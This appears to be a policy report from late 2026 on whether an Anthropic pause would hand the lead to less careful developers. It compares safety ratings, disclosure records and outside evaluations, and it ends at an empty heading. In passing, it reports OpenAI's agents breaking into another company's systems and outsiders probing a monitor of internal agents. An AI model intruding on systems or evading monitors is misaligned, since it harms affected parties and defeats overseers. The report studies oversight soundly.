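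There seem to be no good figures on where Fable's users went, and the episode was a poor test of which developer would take the lead anyway. The model had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could go back to Opus 4.8 without switching to another developer.

Anthropic kept its lead. Soon after Fable 5 returned, it had the highest score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects to a professional standard. It completed 16.1% of the projects, about twice as many as the next best model, Opus 4.8.

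This is decent evidence that a leading developer can lose about three weeks of sales without losing its position, but much weaker evidence about a voluntary pause. The order stopped Anthropic from offering two models, but not from training or research. Rivals also had no reason to read the order as a warning from Anthropic about AI in general, since Anthropic disputed the government's concern. In a voluntary pause, nobody would be restricting OpenAI.

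An earlier case is closer to a voluntary pause, although it involved only one model. In April, Anthropic chose not to release Mythos widely. This kept a dangerous model out of general use, but OpenAI had a model that month that was nearly as capable at cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the early version of Mythos scored 165 on Epoch's index for cybersecurity skills, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162. By October the two companies were tied at 171.

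### Would rivals stop too

The replacement argument fails if the main rivals would join a pause, and in September 2026 their leaders sounded willing. On a Saturday morning, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. By that night, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had argued two days earlier against slowing down.

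But they agreed to a plan with conditions, which did not commit them to stop just because Anthropic had stopped. Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone, which was to give outside evaluators desks, laptops and access much like an employee's. The second step, the slowdown itself, relied on regulation of every American frontier developer, so that no company would lose ground by slowing, along with voluntary standards and an exemption from competition law. Amodei suggested "checkpoints" at which a model with a certain dangerous ability would need proof of certain safety properties before release.

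Altman had said similar things before. Axios reported that he said pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped word a petition by AI company employees for an international framework. According to the petition, competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing down alone. People who believe that are unlikely to follow a rival who tries it, but they might well support a law.

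The companies' next releases also suggest that their agreement was conditional. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, with a score above the trend, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. None of them broke a promise by doing so, since the rules they wanted did not yet exist. But because Anthropic also kept releasing models, its rivals' conduct that autumn can't show how they would respond if it stopped.

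A rival might be more willing to pause over evidence of a danger than in response to an appeal. OpenAI halted its own training for a time after its agents broke into another company's systems, so its leaders will stop for a danger they have seen themselves. If Anthropic paused because of a specific failure, and published enough for OpenAI and Google to find the same failure in their own models, they seem much more likely to join. A pause on general principle would give them less reason to join.

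China's government has offered little encouragement. Parekh summarized that September weekend by saying that Washington and Beijing had both left the matter to the companies. Amodei's third step was an agreement with China, which could take several forms. He thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. Between these he put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on Cold War nuclear arms treaties, which he called "just on the edge of possible".

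If Anthropic alone paused, Chinese developers would presumably carry on, but so would the American companies ahead of them. Some Chinese progress may depend on copying the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities illicitly. If copying explains much of the progress at companies like Alibaba, they would find it easier to follow closely than to lead.

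### The likely successors

The odds below are rough judgements. They assume that Anthropic pauses alone and that the government does not hold back any one rival.

| Successor | Pause of up to three months | Pause of two years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 40% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 35% |
| xAI or Meta | 3% | 15% |
| A Chinese developer | 2% | 10% |

OpenAI is the developer most likely to take the lead during a short pause, because it ranks second on both broad indices and already ranks first on one other test. For Google to lead instead, it would need a very good release or OpenAI would need to have a bad few months.

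Over two years, Google's chips and profits would nearly make up for its current gap. xAI and Meta have the money to catch up, and in two years one of them could hire the people it needs. A Chinese developer would have to overcome a large shortage of chips and a gap that has not fallen below four months since 2023. Its chances would be better if copying American models contributed less to Chinese progress than Anthropic suspects, or if American controls on chip exports failed.

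Government action could easily change the ranking. In June, it held back two of these companies within two weeks. If OpenAI received a similar order while Anthropic was pausing, Google would take the lead.

In the terms of the earlier calculation, OpenAI and Google together account for about 95% of the weight for a short pause and 75% for a long one. The second premise therefore depends mainly on how careful those two companies are, unless another developer would be far more dangerous.

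## Independent ratings of safety practice

Outside groups have rated developers' safety practices since at least 2024, and they usually rank Anthropic first. This supports the second premise of the replacement argument, that the successor would be less careful. The strength of that support depends on who the successor would be, because Anthropic rates slightly above OpenAI and far above xAI.

The fullest ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July.

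### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it comes from public sources such as system cards, policies, research papers, test results and news reports. The institute also sends each company 35 questions about things companies rarely publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

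Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then grade the companies. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and decides how much each indicator matters. They give each company one letter per domain, judged against an absolute standard rather than against the other companies. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

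Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the score, whether it has four indicators, like existential safety, or ten, like information sharing.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. But one unusual reviewer probably couldn't change the order at the top. If five people graded every domain and one raised OpenAI by a full letter in all six, OpenAI's overall score would rise by 0.2, about half of Anthropic's lead over it. Further down, where Z.ai and Alibaba are 0.01 apart, a single changed grade could reverse their order.

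The evidence stops at 3 June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 six days later, and all the models now at the frontier came out after that.

### The scores and the likely successor

| Developer | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Points behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | – |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.34 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.78 |
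| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | 1.79 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 2.19 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 2.33 |

Anthropic's defenders can cite its 2.01-point lead over xAI, while critics can cite its smaller lead over OpenAI of 0.38 points, roughly one step on the grading scale (such as from C+ to B-). Both comparisons are correct, but neither accounts for how likely each rival is to take Anthropic's place.

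The next table averages the rivals' scores using three sets of chances. The first two are the rough odds given earlier for a short and a long pause. The third treats all eight rivals as equally likely, which is what people in effect assume when they compare Anthropic with "the rest of the industry". Where the odds lump companies together, the calculation splits the chance equally between xAI and Meta, and equally among the three Chinese developers in the index. (The institute did not rate Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.)

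| Chances of taking over | Successor's average score | Points behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of up to three months: OpenAI 75%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI or Meta 3%, a Chinese developer 2% | 2.16 | 0.50 |
| Pause of two years: OpenAI 40%, Google DeepMind 35%, xAI or Meta 15%, a Chinese developer 10% | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| All eight rivals equally likely | 1.10 | 1.56 |

Using the odds for a short pause, the expected drop is half a grade point, a third of the drop the industry average suggests. The drop is larger for a two-year pause, and more than half of that larger drop comes from xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, although their combined chance of taking the lead is only one in four. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from OpenAI to xAI lowers the successor's average grade by another 0.16 points.

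Anthropic is also further from an A than its likely successor is from Anthropic. It would need another 1.34 points to reach 4.0.

These scores can't be used directly in the earlier inequality, which compares probabilities of catastrophe, because nobody has shown how much a grade point changes that probability. Suppose, as a pure guess, that each additional point lowers it by two percentage points. A short pause would then add about one percentage point of risk by changing which lab leads, and would be worth making if the extra time reduced the risk by more than that. If each point lowered the risk by ten percentage points instead, the extra time would have to reduce it by more than about five.

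### Where the leaders differ

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment: tests for dangerous abilities, by the company and outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms: benchmark results, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety: plans and research for controlling far more capable AI | D+ | D+ | D | F |
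| Governance and accountability: legal structure, whistleblowing | B | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing: openness, public messaging, positions on regulation | B+ | B- | B- | D |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is largest in governance, where its grade is a full letter higher. Both companies publish a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers thought OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers had not matched its policy. The next largest gaps are in information sharing and current harms. Anthropic publishes both its models' standing instructions and a description of how they should behave, while OpenAI publishes only the description. Reviewers also found Anthropic more supportive of safety laws.

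OpenAI ranks first in risk assessment, though the letter grades don't show it. Reviewers credited it with testing for a wider range of dangers and using more varied outside testers. One reviewer praised Anthropic's tests of whether its models scheme or can do AI research unaided. Another criticized Anthropic for having no independent audit and little outside testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the same poor grade in existential safety. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three companies, and attributed their lead in this domain to a longer research record and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement. This is a difficulty for the replacement argument, because losing control of AI is one of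 the main dangers that make Anthropic want a careful company in the lead.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), allows a better comparison because it gives exact scores for each domain. In the three domains that bear most directly on catastrophe (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety), Anthropic averaged 2.35, OpenAI 2.18 and Google DeepMind 2.09. In the other three, Anthropic averaged 3.00 and OpenAI 2.44. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore 0.17 points in the first group and 0.56 in the second. The July letter grades suggest an even larger difference between the two leads.

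Governance also matters for preventing catastrophe, since an employee who finds a dangerous flaw needs a safe way to report it and someone with the power to act on it. The comparison therefore shouldn't count only the first three domains. But a large part of Anthropic's lead comes from openness, governance and everyday safety, and a smaller part from how it tests for extreme dangers and plans to control them.

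xAI is different. It was 1.32 points behind Anthropic in the three domains closest to catastrophe, so the case against xAI as a successor doesn't depend on how the domains are weighted.

### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) began the series in December 2024 and covered six companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) followed in July 2025 and covered seven.

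| Developer | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

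Anthropic has ranked first in every edition. Its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.81 points to 0.36 in the first year and has barely changed since. Some of the early drop probably came from changes in method, because the institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and changed part of the panel after the first edition. Later changes to the indicators and the panel were smaller.

Scores below the top three vary more between editions. Since July 2025, the top three scores have changed by an average of 0.11 points per edition, compared with 0.32 for the others. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next. The institute began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation in the edition where DeepSeek gained, which may have contributed, but reviewers still had that explanation when the score fell.

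The most striking changes came between December 2025 and July 2026, when xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The ranks exaggerate these changes, because xAI, Z.ai and Meta were within 0.07 points of each other in December and almost any change in their scores would have reordered them. Without the information-sharing domain, Meta would already have led xAI in December, by 1.15 to 0.97.

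xAI's loss of 0.52 points is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it is not simply a measure of worse behaviour. Its grade fell from C to D in information sharing and from D to F in governance, and those two domains account for roughly half the loss or more. xAI had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition and did not answer this one. In December its answers had given reviewers details of an otherwise unpublished whistleblowing policy. Meta did the opposite, answering in 2026 after declining in 2025, and its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+.

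xAI's worst reported conduct had surprisingly little effect. Reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children and "undressed" photographs of real people. But xAI already had an F for current harms, with 0.57 points. Losing all of those points would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1.

Anthropic's own score has a similar limitation. Its safety-framework grade rose from C+ to B- in the same half year in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Reviewers noticed, and one wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put the weakened pledges in its headline. But the reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for a detailed framework and for promising outside reviews. The grade averages these strengths with the loss of the pledge,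 so the grade alone doesn't show that the pledge was dropped.

The index is therefore a poor guide to how xAI, Meta or DeepSeek would behave if one of them took the lead in two years. Four more editions would come out by then, and a score has halved from one edition to the next. This matters less for the successor's average, because those companies are unlikely to take over. If the scores of xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers were all off by half a point, the two-year average would move by only about 0.13, compared with 0.38 if the scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both off by the same amount.

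The prediction therefore depends mostly on whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep up their present practices. Their scores have been fairly steady for half a year, which offers some reassurance about a short pause but very little about a long one. Neither company held a long, uncontested lead during that time, so the scores can't show how either would behave with one.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores companies' published safety policies as a percentage of good practice. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and considered all five policies weak. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024.

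SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI a close second. They disagree about Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed behind Meta and only just ahead of xAI. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, explained that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A rating based on policy commitments therefore makes Google look like a much worse successor than a rating that also counts research and testing.

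SaferAI's scores for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, weighted by each lab's short-pause odds of being the successor, average about 30%, five points below Anthropic's score. The gap is again modest, and it is much smaller than the gap between Anthropic's score and 100%.

The agreement between the two organisations is worth less than it looks, because they share evidence. The July 2025 edition of the index took its safety-frameworks assessment from SaferAI. Later editions left the scoring to the institute's own reviewers but kept SaferAI's indicators, and for 2026 SaferAI also supplied its evidence. The graders can still reach different results. In December 2025 the institute's reviewers scored Google DeepMind's framework at 2.45, just behind Anthropic's 2.65, although SaferAI had found a wide gap between the two companies earlier that year. (Google had expanded its framework by then, so the difference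 isn't only a matter of judgement.)

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. It also overlaps with the index, because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research in the existential-safety domain. Stein-Perlman last updated the project in September 2025, so it can't confirm any of the 2026 scores.

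In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on whether their public conduct met the voluntary commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to protect model weights. A zero may mean that a company has poor security or that it has published nothing about its security. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they keep such promises.

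That study matters here because the rival most likely to replace a safety-focused lab scored highest. It was narrower than the index, covering only whether companies had kept two-year-old promises that all the leading American developers had made. A company can keep those promises and still have no plan for controlling a far more capable model. Still, the study shows that not every outside assessment ranks Anthropic as the most careful developer.

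Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It does not rate companies' safety practices.

All of these sources depend at least partly on what companies choose to publish. When several groups read much the same documents and rank the companies similarly, the ranking is unlikely to be the result of one group's eccentric grading, but the documents are no less likely to be misleading.

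### Does the index reward openness rather than care?

The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company with excellent private safeguards and few publications would get a low grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

Leaving out the information-sharing domain reduces Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.36 to 0.29 points on the exact scores from December 2025, and barely changes it on the July 2026 letter grades. So credit for openness itself explains only part of the gap.

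Openness also affects scores in the other domains, and there is no simple way to subtract its effect. Reviewers can grade a company's tests for dangerous abilities only if the company describes them. But cooperating with the institute is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good grade. Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering the survey, while xAI answered it for three editions and never got more than a D. In 2024, a company that refused to engage lost one grade step in a single domain, which would have lowered its overall score by only about 0.05.

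The objection is strongest for companies about which little is known. DeepSeek has no published safety framework and did not answer the survey, so its F partly reflects missing evidence. The Chinese developers also work under binding national rules, so they have less reason to write the voluntary policies that American companies publish. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- for current harms, where benchmark results count. That is one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Their F grades for risk assessment may understate what they do in private. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish much more, so the index is probably most reliable for the two companies most likely to replace a safety-focused lab.

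Openness is arguably also weak evidence of care. A company that runs good tests has good reason to publish them, at least in outline, because customers and regulators will give it credit. If a company publishes nothing for a long time, that should somewhat lower estimates of how careful it is.

### Can anyone trust what the companies report?

The institute can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are true. It also can't grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights, since they rarely publish the figure.

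If every company exaggerated equally, the gaps between their ratings would remain. But a safety-focused developer may have more to gain from looking safe than its rivals do, because its reputation for safety helps it recruit staff and win customers. The index does not rule out the possibility that Anthropic leads partly because it presents its practices more favorably.

Some of the evidence, however, comes from outsiders. The current-harms domain uses benchmarks from Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and others, as well as court cases and news reports. Anthropic led there in December 2025 with 2.43 points, against 2.10 for Google DeepMind and 1.77 for OpenAI, so its lead doesn't depend only on what it reports about itself. But benchmarks test existing models on known questions, which is very different from testing how a company would handle a model that could escape its control.

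Reviewers also marked Anthropic down when it reported changes they disliked. In August 2025 it began training its models on customers' conversations by default, and its grade for current harms fell from B- to C+ in the next edition. Reviewers could penalize this change because it was public, but they would not have noticed if the company had quietly shortened a safety test.

### A rating by campaigners

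The Future of Life Institute describes its index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" on the companies it grades. Its leaders also use the results to argue their case. Discussing the December 2025 grades, Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that many companies were chasing superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely. Some reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which lobbies for AI regulation, and Krueger called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the grades.

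If a panel grades every lab too harshly, all the scores fall but the gaps between them stay roughly the same. Harsh grading is therefore a good reason to distrust a headline that no lab scored above a C+, but a much weaker reason to distrust the finding that OpenAI is slightly behind Anthropic.

Favouritism towards Anthropic would be more serious, but the institute is unlikely to favour the company. Tegmark has called Anthropic the guiltiest company on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic still came first in July, although the reviewers criticised its military work and urged it to restore its pledge to pause.

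The institute's views could also affect the scores more subtly, through its choice of indicators. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighed all ten information-sharing indicators equally, those two could add at most about 0.14 points to an overall score. A third indicator is whether a company's leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks, which Anthropic's leaders often do. A sceptic who thinks those risks are exaggerated would drop such indicators, and perhaps the whole existential-safety domain. Dropping the domain would not help Anthropic's rivals much, because the top three companies have nearly the same grade in it. The replacement argument also depends on catastrophic risks being real, so anyone using the index to test that argument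 has to accept the institute's view on that point.

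## Disclosure and outside testing

The leading American developers now usually publish a system card on the day they release a flagship model. They did this much less reliably in early 2025, and those that fell short included OpenAI and Google, the two companies most likely to take the lead if Anthropic paused.

### The record of system cards

The main disputes over late and missing reports concerned models released between January 2025 and February 2026.

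| Model | Release | Safety report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Technical paper, same day | No tests for dangerous abilities; DeepSeek added safety results in September |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | None at release | Everything |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as a preview | Short model card about three weeks later, fuller one in late April | First version had almost nothing on dangerous abilities |
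| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | Model card, same day | Described tests for weapons and hacking risks without giving results |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | Everything |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Same day | Model size, computing power used |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 22 May 2025 | Same day | Model size, computing power used |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | About six weeks later | No safety results when users got the model |
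| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Model size, computing power used |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Model size, computing power used |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | Same day | Model size, computing power used |

Google defended its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the model was still experimental. But the public could already use it, and a preview label doesn't protect them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

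OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a system card. This was reasonable, since the more capable o3 came out two days later with a full system card. But OpenAI itself decides which of its models count as frontier models. It had also released its research agent, deep research, about three weeks before publishing the agent's system card.

xAI had the worst record of the American companies. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a report, and it published one in August. It has done better since, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found "gaping holes" in its tests in July 2026, including no data on whether its models can do AI research. DeepSeek publishes detailed technical papers but has no safety framework to compare its results with.

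The table shows a late or missing report for each of OpenAI, Google and xAI, and no late or missing reports for Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek. However, the reports from Meta and DeepSeek gave no results on dangerous abilities. The lapses at OpenAI and Google date from the spring of 2025, so Anthropic and its likely successors now differ little in how punctually they publish.

A system card also appears too late to cover the risks of internal use. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and they never release some of them. Anthropic's risk reports cover some of these internal models. The institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely.

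### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the third edition of an annual rating that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began in 2023. The team collects information on each company's practices, gives a point for each of its 100 indicators that the company satisfies, and lets companies respond before it finalises the scores. For this edition, it contacted 23 companies and scored 13.

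The scores below are from December 2025, and Aigazine reported most of them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists the models and which companies prepared their own reports.

| Developer | Score out of 100 | Model | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Granite 3.3 | IBM |
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude 4 | Index team |
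| Google | 41 | Gemini 2.5 | Google |
| OpenAI | 35 | o3 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen 3 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 3 | Index team |

The successor's average score, weighted by the rough odds for a short pause, is about 36, or 10 points below Anthropic's. For a two-year pause, it is about 35. The length of the pause barely changes the average because OpenAI's score is close to those of DeepSeek and Meta.

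Many indicators concern training data, labour, energy use and the effects on customers, so IBM's score does not measure its safety. A company that makes modest models for businesses can disclose nearly all of this without managing a model that might help build a weapon. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic and nine other companies lost points for disclosing nothing important about their environmental impact. This criticism is fair but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

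Publishing model weights doesn't guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek and Meta let people download the models in the table but say little about how they made them.

The average score fell to 40, which Stanford University (2025) called a significant decline from the year before. The team had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect changes in behaviour alone. Changes in rank are somewhat safer to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that, among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI dropped from the top two places to the bottom two, while Anthropic rose from the lower half to second.

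### Who gets to test, and who controls the results

Outside testers can check a company's claims only as far as the company lets them. The UK's AI Security Institute and specialist firms such as Apollo Research have tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before release. On its website, METR lists work on trial risk assessments with the same three companies and with Meta and Amazon, but none with xAI or the Chinese developers.

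OpenAI's outside testing is at least as broad as Anthropic's, which is partly why the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. OpenAI has also let outsiders test more than its finished models. In 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and published the weaknesses they found. But when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report because it drew on confidential information.

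Anthropic has had similar power over METR. The two organisations' reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can achieve under such terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

The next review was much more critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence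 alone.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or cut any part of it, but did neither. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and DeepSeek had no control over what the center published. But by then anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

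### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR carried out its most ambitious study of a developer, to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work. They interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

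Most of the team estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the old rate.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic runs internally. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less to such tests.

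METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without the extra help from AI.

The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact anything not already public and removed most of what METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

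Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes his view that AI is speeding up research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The replacement argument gives this defence some force. If Anthropic's rivals are less careful, publishing methods that help them progress faster would be a poor way to protect the public. But an ordinary company guarding its trade secrets would make the same redactions, so we can't tell from them which motive mattered more. The bottlenecks and forecasts are also what a government would most want to know when deciding how urgently to act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI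 in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. The split would have been unusually good evidence of care, since it measures what a company gives up for safety.

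METR disclosed two weaknesses of its own. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

In its August risk report, published before METR's assessment, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied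 an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was true of the central estimate but still misleading. METR found that it understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress once it observes or expects a doubling of the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Such an acceleration is part of one of the two situations in which Anthropic has promised to delay development. Readers of the August report would have thought the threshold was still some way off.

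METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a stock market filing that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

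That is a failure of disclosure by the developer with the best reputation for disclosure. An outside evaluator with access to confidential documents corrected the impression about three months later.

### Embedded evaluators

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September would check that Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished products and how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

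Anthropic has partly carried this out. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six people, who have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. METR's study of acceleration began two months before this announcement, so it is at most an early indication of how the new system will work.

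The second evaluator is the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in Anthropic, but Accenture has a different conflict of interest. It also earns money by helping its clients use Claude, so METR looks like the more independent of the two.

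Other developers have only partly matched the promise. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but they could meet that pledge by giving much less access than a desk and a staff login. OpenAI's three-week exercise with METR and Redwood came closer, but it was a single test of one system. As of early December, no other frontier developer seems to have given outsiders the same continuing access.

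### What the law now requires

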